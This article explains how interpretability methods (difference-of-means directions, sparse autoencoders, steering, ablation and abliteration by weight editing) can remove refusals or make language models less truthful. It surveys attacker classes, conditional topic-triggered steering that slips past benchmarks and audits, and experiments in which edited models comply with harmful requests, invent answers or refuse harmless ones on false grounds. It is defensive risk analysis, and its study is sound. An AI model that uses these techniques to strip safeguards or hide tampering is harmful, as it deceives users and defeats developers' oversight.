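# Can Interpretability Tools That Control a Model's Honesty Be Used for Misuse and Sabotage?

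## How changing a model's internal signals changes its behaviour

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model as it turns input into output. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers have found internal signals in these models that accompany particular behaviours, and they can often change the behaviour by changing the signal. Most of them hope to make models safer and more honest. The same methods can also make a model less honest, and someone might be able to do this without the people who rely on the model noticing.

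Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2, a small chat model from Google, about a made-up basketball player called Wilson Brown, and the model declined to answer. The researchers then raised one internal signal, which is normally active when the model reads a name it has facts about, and asked the same question again without retraining the model. It invented an answer. Across 100 questions about unknown people and things, though, raising that signal made the model decline only slightly less often, while deleting an opposite "unknown" signal had a large effect.

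### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. The model's weights are set during training and stay the same for every text it reads, while its activations are computed anew each time.

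*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how activations move through a model's layers. Each token has a running vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any layer the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. This matters for tampering because a vector that a person adds at a middle layer reaches the later layers in the same way as a layer's own output does.

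A single number in the stream rarely means much by itself. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that each concept involves many of a model's neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Directions are more often meaningful. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as whether the model is about to refuse. To find how much of a direction an activation contains, researchers take the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products.

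The simplest way to find a direction is to average a model's activations over each of two sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this for chat models with harmful and harmless requests. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used questions about real things and matching questions about invented ones to get a direction for missing knowledge.

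In a simplified example, a model's residual stream holds only three numbers. Its average activation is (5, 5, 2) over questions about invented people and (2, 1, 2) over questions about real people. The difference is v = (3, 4, 0). Dividing v by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which points in the same direction but has length 1. The average activation for invented people contains 0.6×5 + 0.8×5 = 7 units of r, and the average for real people contains 2.

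Subtracting one set's average from the other's captures everything that differs between the two sets, including differences that are irrelevant to the behaviour. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, the difference of averages also included the topics of the questions and how recent their subjects were. A trained classifier found a different direction in the same model, but that direction largely tracked the stock phrase about a "knowledge cutoff" that the model used to open its refusals. Someone can therefore use a direction to control a behaviour without understanding what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call theirs a refusal direction because of its effect, and concede that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing easily named.

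A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without anyone sorting prompts beforehand. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are a large dictionary of directions, and the f's are numbers showing how strongly each direction is present. Training penalises the network for bad reconstructions and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. A person then looks at the texts on which a direction is active and names it. A direction with a human-readable meaning is called a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and extracted millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature and asked the model about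 its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Another feature was active on scam emails. Claude would normally refuse to write a scam email, but it drafted one when the researchers set that feature high enough. Anthropic pointed out that its users cannot change the model's internal signals in this way.

### Steering and ablation

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

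h becomes h + a·v

The size of a sets how hard to push, and its sign sets which way. An SAE feature works just as well as a difference of averages, because raising f₁ by some amount in the sum above adds that amount of d₁ to h.

Suppose the toy model gets a new question about an invented person, with activation h = (6, 3, 4). This activation contains 0.6×6 + 0.8×3 = 6 units of r, close to the "invented" average of 7. Steering with a = −1 gives (6, 3, 4) − (3, 4, 0) = (3, −1, 4), which contains only 1 unit. Along this direction, the activation now resembles one for a question about a real person, and later layers will treat it that way. Steering with a = +1 gives (9, 7, 4), which contains 11 units, and the model would then tend to say it doesn't know. Stronger steering is not always better, and Itai and colleagues found that some of their interventions made the text collapse into repetition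 or similar faults.

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h becomes h − (r·h) r

For the same h, the dot product r·h is 6, so ablation removes 6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.6, 4.8, 0). This leaves (2.4, −1.8, 4), whose dot product with r is 0.6×2.4 − 0.8×1.8 = 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation removes however much of r each activation contains. Ablating the two averages, (5, 5, 2) and (2, 1, 2), turns both into (0.8, −0.6, 2), which erases the only difference between the two kinds of question in the toy model. In a real model, some differences would remain along other directions, so ablation may weaken a behaviour without eliminating it.

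Neither operation changes the third number. This is why researchers hope to change one behaviour with little effect on others, though they need experiments to find out how far this works.

### Writing the change into the weights

Ablation as described so far needs software that interferes with the model each time it runs. Arditi and colleagues proved that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. A layer produces its contribution to the residual stream by multiplying some input t by a matrix of weights W. The edit replaces that matrix:

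W becomes W − r(rᵀW)

This removes from each column of W the part that lies along r, so the layer's output has no component in that direction, whatever its input.

To see that the two routes agree, suppose that the stream holds h, already free of r, and a layer adds Wt. Ablating afterwards gives

(h + Wt) − r(rᵀ(h + Wt)) = h − r(rᵀh) + (W − r(rᵀW))t

Since h contains no r, the term r(rᵀh) is zero, leaving h plus the output of the edited matrix. The same argument applies at the next layer. It holds only if the starting vectors also contain no r, so the edit has to cover everything that writes to the stream, including the matrix that produces those vectors.

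Ablation at run time and editing the weights give the same result in the toy example. Suppose the stream is (2.4, −1.8, 4) after ablation and the next layer adds (3, 4, 1). Their sum is (5.4, 2.2, 5), which contains 5 units of r. Removing them at run time leaves (2.4, −1.8, 5). With edited weights, the layer adds only (0, 0, 1), so the sum is also (2.4, −1.8, 5).

The same finding therefore yields two tools. The first is a run-time control, which the model's operator could switch on for some conversations and off for others. The second is an altered checkpoint, a saved version of the model with edited weights. It has the same size and shape as the original, runs in ordinary software and keeps its new behaviour when copied. Using this edit to remove refusal permanently is commonly called abliteration.

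### Four behaviours that are easy to confuse

Safety refusal is declining a request because it seems harmful. Knowledge abstention is declining because the model does not know the answer, as Gemma did at first with Wilson Brown. The two can look nearly alike, since both may begin with an apology.

Stated confidence is the level of certainty a model expresses in an answer, in words or as a percentage. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that gives a physician a diagnosis with 95% stated confidence, when its diagnoses of that kind are right only 40% of the time.

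A model is truthful when what it states is true, and it can fail at this in more than one way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates dishonesty, where a system states something it "believes" to be false, from incompetence, where it states a falsehood that it assesses as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying, makes this distinction measurable by treating the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie as its belief. Honesty is then whether the model's statements match its beliefs, and accuracy is whether those beliefs match the facts. The invented answer about Wilson Brown doesn't fit either kind of failure well, because the model seems to have had no belief about him.

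One reason a change in one behaviour need not change the others is that their directions can be perpendicular or nearly so. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If stated confidence in the toy model ran along (0, 0, 1), it would be perpendicular to r, and the operations on r would not have changed it, because none of them moved the third number. With a cosine of 0.19, pushing the activation 10 units along one direction would move it 1.9 units along the other.

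Itai and colleagues measured that cosine of 0.19 between the directions for missing knowledge and for harm in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter). Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found far more overlap, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in method. Son and colleagues report the cosine from the layer where the two directions are most similar, and their unanswerable questions closely resemble their harmful ones. For instance, one question asks for a fictional person's phone number and its harmful counterpart asks for a real person's. According to Son and colleagues, a shared signal first leads the model to refuse, and only the last layers distinguish whether the reason is missing knowledge or harm.

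Even a small overlap can matter. When Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played a certain film character, the model answered that it was unsure. After they subtracted the direction for harm, which has no obvious connection to film, the model named an actress who does not exist. The overlap is only partial, however. When Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Adding refusal was much less selective, since any of the eleven refusal directions they tried made the models decline more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. This can also make a model less truthful, because refusing harmless questions withholds accurate information, which *The Unintended Trade-off of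 AI Alignment* (2025) describes as a loss "by omission".

A model's stated confidence is more closely tied to whether it abstains than to whether it is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.51 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most tests, they predicted the later choice clearly better than they predicted correctness. Steering one model along a confidence direction also changed how often it withdrew its answers, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a similar test of internal confidence. Miao and Ungar found that the direction for stated confidence was almost perpendicular to the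 one that predicts correctness, with a cosine below 0.04. In principle, someone could therefore make a model sound surer without changing its answers, but this depends on the task. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, steering its confidence also lowered its accuracy.

A model can be wrong without any internal sign that it lacks knowledge, so one that abstains when it detects such a sign can still give false answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes an attempt to train a Llama model to decline whenever it would otherwise answer falsely. After training on errors in which the model had recalled little about the subject, it declined in 82% of new cases of that kind, but in only 28% of cases where the error came from things it did associate with the subject. The signal behind "I don't know" seems to track whether the model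 is recalling anything much more than whether what it recalls is true. Removing that signal should therefore mostly harm its responses to questions it would have declined, and a test made up of questions it can already answer could easily miss the change.

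## Who could use such control, and how to judge what it adds

People might change a model's internal signals to misuse the model or to sabotage it. Misuse means using a model to do harm that its makers tried to prevent, such as writing scam emails. The person doing it knows that the model has changed, and the victims are usually people outside the conversation. Sabotage means secretly making a model worse for its own users, for instance by making it invent answers where it used to admit ignorance. It works only as long as those users don't know about it.

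Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "sabotage" more narrowly, to mean making a model less capable. They use "subversion" to mean making a model serve the attacker's interests, for example by quietly favouring one government's views. Making a model less truthful could be sabotage if the falsehoods are random, or subversion if they help the attacker.

### Classes of attacker

Later threat analyses often build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Each class covers operations up to a certain size:

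| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
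| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept these classes unchanged when it extended RAND's framework from weights to research know-how. RAND put insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, although insiders have far less money and skill and much better access. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

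RAND's analysis covers only the theft or copying of weights, though RAND also considers it important to protect models from tampering. RAND's classes probably overstate what an insider needs for tampering. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which RAND considers an advantage for the defender because such large transfers are easier to monitor. A steering vector has one number for each entry in the residual stream, so it would take up well under a megabyte even for a large model, and an insider who installs one doesn't have to get anything out of the company. An outsider would still have to break in first.

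More recent analyses pay more attention to insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) identifies two main threats from the models that developers use internally, which are misuse by employees and contractors with privileged access and harmful actions by the models themselves. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders don't need the elaborate intrusions that outsiders do. It mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code, although few details are public. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), foreign states are trying to recruit insiders and to get people hired for remote jobs under false identities. A junior employee could therefore have a state's resources behind them, a combination that a single scale from OC1 to OC5 doesn't capture well.

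Banerjee and Aarne think that states are the most likely to tamper with a model and that insiders are moderately likely to. They doubt that ordinary criminals would bother, because stealing data or demanding a ransom pays better. These are judgements, since hardly any cases are known.

### What each kind of access allows

For judging steering and weight edits, what a person can reach matters more than how large their budget is.

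| Actor | What they can change | Whom they could harm | Easier means they already have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who can change the serving software | Activations, while the model runs | The developer's users | Changing the hidden instructions that the model gets before each conversation |
| Employee who can change the weights | The checkpoint | Everyone who uses that checkpoint | Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) |
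| Thief of weights | Anything in the stolen copy | Outsiders, through misuse; users of any service the thief runs | Fine-tuning |
| Redistributor of an open-weight model | Anything in the redistributed copy | People who download it, and outsiders | Fine-tuning |
| Supplier of steering vectors | The vector that others add to their own models | Operators who install it, and their users | Supplying harmful code or fine-tuned weights |
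| Ordinary user | Their own prompts | Outsiders, through misuse | Jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) |

The first employee's position is easy to underrate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It rates the risk that someone manipulates the model as "high" for permission to modify activations or weights and "medium" for access to the computing infrastructure. But anyone who controls the software that runs a model can also modify its activations, so the second rating looks too low for steering. The paper stresses that its ratings are only indicative, and it describes infrastructure access as the hardest kind to detect and revoke.

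An employee who edits the weights has to get the edited checkpoint into use. Banerjee and Aarne call the general form of this a model swap, in which someone replaces the legitimate model with a bad one prepared separately. They worry about senior executives, who can often override security controls, and about junior engineers, who handle weights directly and attract less attention.

Someone who steals a model has complete control over the stolen copy but none over the original. RAND observes that running a stolen model without restrictions takes little more than computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, so theft leads easily to misuse. Sabotaging the developer's users is harder because they continue to use the developer's own copy. The thief can reach them only by redistributing an altered version that they then adopt, or by getting it back into the developer's supply chain.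 Getting it into the supply chain requires much the same access as a dishonest employee has.

Someone who redistributes an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights. A person who downloads a version openly advertised as having no refusals gets what they wanted, and any harm falls on others. It would be sabotage if the redistributor described the model as only faster, for example, but had also made it less willing to admit ignorance.

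RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a developer includes attacks through outside code, and a supplier of ready-made steering vectors is in a similar position to a supplier of that code. Nobody can tell what a vector does by reading its numbers. A vector might also do harm that its supplier didn't intend. Because directions overlap, a vector sold as making answers more concise could also make the model slightly less likely to say "I don't know".

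Ordinary users normally can't access a model's activations, so steering adds nothing to what they can do directly. They can still try jailbreaks, but Hurel and colleagues explain that a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged and its effect ends with the session, whereas manipulating the model affects everyone who uses it afterwards.

### Four questions about added risk

All of these actors except the ordinary user could make a model less truthful without any interpretability research. We should therefore judge a tool by the risk it adds, which is the harm it makes possible, easier to cause, or harder to notice, compared with what the same person could do without it. Four questions help to estimate this added risk.

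- Is the change cheaper? The cost includes finding a direction that works, as well as applying it.
- Is it more selective? A selective change alters the intended behaviour and leaves the model's other abilities alone.
- Is it easier to reverse? An operator can switch run-time steering off and leave the original weights as they were.
- Is it harder to notice, and for whom?

How much such control adds depends on what alternative an actor has. The main alternative to run-time steering is changing the model's hidden instructions, which is also cheap and easy to undo, so steering would have to be more selective or less conspicuous to add much. The alternative to editing the weights is fine-tuning, and in that case a saving in cost could matter.

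They also depend on the purpose. A thief who wants help with a crime doesn't care whether the change is noticeable or reversible, and only needs the model to comply and remain capable. A method that is easy to apply but that users notice within a day is nearly useless to a saboteur. Evidence that a method easily removes refusals is therefore relevant to misuse but has little bearing on sabotage.

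### Steering only when a topic comes up

The steering described so far applies to every text. In conditional steering, a detector first reads the activations, and the change applies only if the detector finds a certain topic or state:

h becomes h + a·g(h)·v

Here g(h) is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise. Suppose the third number in the toy model measures how medical a text is, and the detector fires when that number exceeds 3. With the same v and a = −1 as before, (6, 3, 4) still becomes (3, −1, 4), and the model treats an invented drug as a known one. The activation (6, 3, 2) doesn't change, so the model still responds that it doesn't recognize an invented basketball player.

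Tampering that affects only one topic could be much harder to find with general tests. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 5 are on the chosen topic, getting all 5 wrong lowers the score by at most half a percentage point. The score of a model that answers about 80% correctly would vary more than that between random sets of questions, since its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000), or about 1.3 points. Comparing the altered model's answers with the original model's on each question would be more sensitive, but the tester would need a trustworthy copy of the original.

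Selectivity depends on the detector's accuracy, however. If 1 question in 1,000 is on the topic and the detector wrongly fires on 1% of the others, it will fire on about ten unrelated questions for every related one, and each false alarm gives somebody a chance to notice the control.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tested a conditional change for a good purpose, reducing overconfidence. They had small models solve mathematics problems and then state whether they were confident, yes or no. When a detector flagged a confident answer as likely to be wrong, the method rescaled some of the model's later internal outputs. Rescaling differs from adding a vector, but the condition works in the same way. In Qwen3-4B, the method changed "yes" to "no" for 82.2% of confident wrong answers and 10.8% of confident correct ones. A gentler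 version did so for 63.3% and 5.1%, respectively. In Gemma3-4B, the main version did so for only 52.5% of the wrong answers and for 11.6% of the correct ones. The answers stayed the same because the change came after the model had written them.

Li and colleagues didn't test the reverse, making a model sound sure only when it is probably wrong. Their results make that seem possible in principle, but they cover only one kind of task and a yes-or-no statement of confidence. Simply adding a difference of averages at the same point had almost no effect, so we can't assume that just any conditional method would work.

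Of the six actors, the employee who controls the serving software is best placed to steer conditionally. Abliteration removes the same direction for every input, so it can't act conditionally, but fine-tuning can produce conditional behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors, where training teaches a model to misbehave only when a certain trigger is present, and consider them already feasible. Conditional steering therefore adds risk only if it beats a backdoor on at least one of the four questions.

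### Undetectable by which check?

An experiment can show that a particular check, run on a particular copy of the model, missed a change, but not that the change is undetectable in general. "Undetectable" therefore always means undetectable by a named check. Five checks matter most.

A file hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and for practical purposes any edit to the weights changes it. The check needs a trustworthy hash of the original. If someone altered the weights before the developer recorded the hash, the altered file will pass. Run-time steering also goes undetected, because it doesn't change the weights file. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the models in use with their reference hashes, but note that this doesn't work during training, when the weights keep changing.

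Benchmarks measure a model's performance on fixed sets of questions. Banerjee and Aarne expect them to reveal a general loss of ability fairly easily. They are much worse at detecting a change that affects only one topic or a behaviour they don't score.

In a behavioural audit, people or programs question the model about chosen subjects and look for patterns in its answers. Banerjee and Aarne think such audits easily find a political bias that is always present but are unlikely to find a backdoor. Similarly, audits should easily find steering that is always on and probably miss steering that is active only on certain topics. The auditors also have to question the system that users get, because testing a clean copy of the weights would not reveal a change in the serving software.

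Internal audits examine a model's weights or activations. Banerjee and Aarne give direct tampering with weights a low priority because it leaves clear traces, but their examples are crude. One sets weights to zero, which is visible in the file, and the other adds random noise, which sharply worsens the model's predictions. Abliteration does neither, but it removes the same direction from every matrix it edits, and an auditor would have to look for that trace specifically. To detect steering at run time, an auditor would need activations from the running system.

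User complaints come from people using the real system, so they can reveal a change wherever someone made it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, give some reason to expect complaints. They steered a small Llama model towards 50 different behaviours and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100. Steering increased the model's tendency to make things up by over 60 points compared with prompting it to do so. But across all the behaviours, relevance averaged 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence averaged 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Users would notice answers that ramble or ignore the question. But both scores fell steadily as the steering got stronger, so weaker steering would be less obvious. A fluent false answer about an obscure person looks much like the mistakes unaltered models make, so even if a user reports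 it, the developer may take it for one of those.

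## Experiments on refusing harmful requests

Researchers have studied safety refusal more closely than any other behaviour they can control from inside a model. Most of this work builds on experiments by Arditi and colleagues on thirteen open-weight chat models. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

### Removing refusal and adding it

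For each model, the researchers computed many candidate directions and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and caused refusal when added, while changing little else. Then they gave the model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. The unaltered models refused nearly all the requests. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the direction cut refusals from 95% to 1% and safe replies from 97% to 15%.

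The two measures differ because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. When the researchers asked an edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it suggested baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, the ingredients of a bath bomb. A low refusal rate therefore overstates how much help a criminal would get.

In the reverse experiment, adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions, which the unaltered models rarely refuse. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful", and declined to list some verbs, saying that would be illegal and unethical. These replies give a false reason for withholding the information. Joad and colleagues found that the reason depends on which refusal direction they add. Some directions make a model claim to be confused by the request, while others make it cite the law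 or say it has no body.

A model can still refuse after ablation. An edited Llama 3 8B could repeat a refusal sentence when asked to, and edited Llama 2 models still refused many requests when given hidden instructions to be safe. On 159 requests from HarmBench, another test set, the attack success rate for the edited Llama 2 70B was 62.9% without its default instructions and 4.4% with them. The same instructions made little difference to edited Qwen models. Someone who runs their own copy can leave the instructions out, so they offer little protection against misuse.

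The refusal direction also helps explain some jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of apparent nonsense that makes Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when appended to them. The string reduced the refusal direction in the model's activations to about the level seen for harmless requests. An ordinary user can therefore sometimes suppress this direction through the prompt alone, although the researchers studied only one string and one model.

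The researchers estimated that editing a model with 70 billion weights cost less than $5 in computing. They concluded that the method makes misuse slightly easier but doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because people could already remove refusal by fine-tuning.

### What happened to truthfulness

Arditi and colleagues also tested the models on general benchmarks before and after editing the weights. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, ARC has school science questions, and GSM8K has math word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The table shows the scores for the largest model in each family and the average change across all thirteen models.

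| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |
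| Average change, all 13 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 | −3.2 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in all thirteen models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Most of these drops would mean little on their own, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all thirteen would fall only about once in 8,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because models from the same family tend to behave alike. The other scores mostly held steady, with a few exceptions, such as Qwen 7B's 6.3-point drop on GSM8K.

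The researchers' explanation is that TruthfulQA comes close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, since its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. One question asks why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B replied that the government doesn't lie about this and that there is no conclusive evidence that UFOs are alien ships. The edited version also said there was no definitive proof, but it went along with the false premise more than the original did by suggesting why governments might hide the truth.

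This explanation is plausible, but Arditi and colleagues don't report the scores by category, which would test it. Removing refusal also doesn't make a model agree with every false claim. When they asked an edited Llama 3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it answered that there was none and explained why the Earth is round. Arditi and colleagues note that earlier researchers also saw TruthfulQA scores fall after removing refusal by fine-tuning, so the loss may come from losing refusal rather than from this method of removing it.

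Steering against refusal works about as well as ablation but does more damage to the model's other behavior. One measure of this damage is the cross-entropy loss on harmless text that the original model wrote, which rises when the altered model assigns that text a lower probability. For Llama 3 8B, the loss was 0.195 originally, 0.213 under ablation and 0.441 under steering, which subtracts the direction. Steering does more damage because it moves activations further from anything the later layers normally receive. In the toy model, the average activation for real people contains 2 units of r, which ablation takes to 0 and steering with a = −1 takes to −3.

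### More than one direction

Arditi and colleagues treated refusal as one behaviour. Joad and colleagues divided it into eleven kinds and computed a direction for each in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some concern safety or policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are responses to requests that are unclear, have no knowable answer, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model is a person. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were nearly the same (0.92), while the direction for incomplete requests was almost perpendicular to some of the safety directions.

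How often models still refuse after ablation of a safety direction depends on the model and the kind of request. Gemma still refused 34 to 45% of each kind of non-safety request, while Llama refused 49% of the requests with no knowable answer and only 11% of the incomplete ones. Llama and Qwen were tested on requests that Gemma had refused, and they might not have refused all of them before ablation, so only Gemma's figures are a before-and-after comparison.

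The researchers also looked for one direction that would remove every kind of refusal, by mixing prompts of all eleven kinds. They report in their main results that this direction removed 70 to 87% of refusals across three models, but their appendix gives the same three figures for directions built in other ways. Directions built from the mixture removed only 35 to 46% on average over five random draws. The different kinds of refusal do seem to share a component, but it's easy to overstate. Even the directions that produced the 70 to 87% figures removed a larger share of safety and policy refusals than of other refusals: 97% against 41% in Gemma, 79% against 52% in Llama, and 92% against 76% in Qwen.

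This matters for honesty because many refusals unrelated to safety are truthful. A model that agrees to transcribe a recording it can't hear will almost certainly make something up. Removing refusal broadly can therefore cause fabrication as well as misuse, although Joad and colleagues measured only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were true.

Finding a direction that works can also be harder than the original results suggest. Two directions computed from different selections of prompts in the same dataset removed 2% and 76% of Gemma's refusals, respectively.

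Other researchers have found several directions even within safety refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging and, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), found "cones" of refusal directions. A cone is the set of all positive mixtures of a few vectors, so a model with such a cone has a whole range of directions that control refusal. They also found that perpendicular directions can still influence each other during interventions. A cosine near 0 is therefore weaker evidence that two behaviours are separate in a real model than in the toy model, which has no later layers to mix the directions. According to Young's review, researchers still disagree about how many directions removal has to target, and some find that one is enough to steer safety refusal.

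Refusal directions transfer between languages much better than between kinds of refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests from English into thirteen other languages. Before ablation, Gemma 2 9B complied with fewer than 8% of the requests in every language except Yoruba, where it complied with 57%. Ablating a direction computed from English prompts raised compliance in every language, including to 87% in Yoruba. Ablating directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all languages in the three models tested this way.

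Wang and colleagues attribute this to refusal directions that are almost parallel across languages. An attacker can therefore use prompts in one language to change how the model refuses in others. Testers could likewise expect English questions to expose an edit made with Thai prompts. The experiments covered only safety refusal, so they don't show whether the signals for missing knowledge also carry over between languages.

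### Are newer models harder to change?

The developer of an automated tool for removing refusals reported in 2026 that methods based on a refusal direction often fail on the latest models. He proposed arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), which adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until harmful requests produce internal outputs like those for harmless ones. Young tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models, using three or four direction-based methods and ARA. Each method had the same number of attempts and the same limit, by one measure, on how much it could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of 972 harmful requests that each model refused, according to an automatic judge.

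| Older → newer model | Unedited | Direction-based methods, average | ARA | Most effective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 77 → 90 | 31 → 42 | 6 → 40 | 4 → 14 |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | 88 → 89 | 61 → 66 | 27 → 1 | 27 → 1 |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | 83 → 84 | 21 → 58 | 13 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Mistral-Small-2409 → Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56 → 74 | 14 → 13 | 5 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
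| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72 → 88 | 25 → 42 | 5 → 19 | 4.7 → 18 |

Refusal is not always harder to remove from newer models. Direction-based methods left much more refusal in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, but slightly less in the newer Mistral. The results also depend heavily on chance. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a different random seed, the refusal rate typically changed by 9 percentage points, and once by 25. Only the OLMo increase was larger than both estimates of this random variation.

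The last column is the most relevant to misuse, because an attacker can try several methods and keep the best result. In every newer model, at least one method brought refusal to 18% or less. Young limited the search, so refusal can be reduced further than these results show. Other people had already published abliterated versions of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B that refused only 1.4% and 0.7% of the requests, respectively. The average scores of these versions on five capability benchmarks stayed within 1 point of the originals. Searching for a direction-based edit to one of the larger models typically took 18 minutes on a single high-end processor.

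The Gemma-4-31B results also suggest that an attacker won't always need interpretability to succeed. The model still refused between 40 and 90% of the requests after the direction-based methods, but almost none after ARA, which doesn't rely on knowing how the model represents refusal. The ARA result comes from a single run. Young didn't run TruthfulQA, so it's still unclear whether these newer models also become less truthful, as the models in the 2024 experiments did.

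### Side effects on optimism and doubt

People who publish abliterated models often present them as the original models with only the refusals removed. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this claim on a task that gave the models no reason to refuse. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. All four models received the same briefings for 18 different weeks and made each prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

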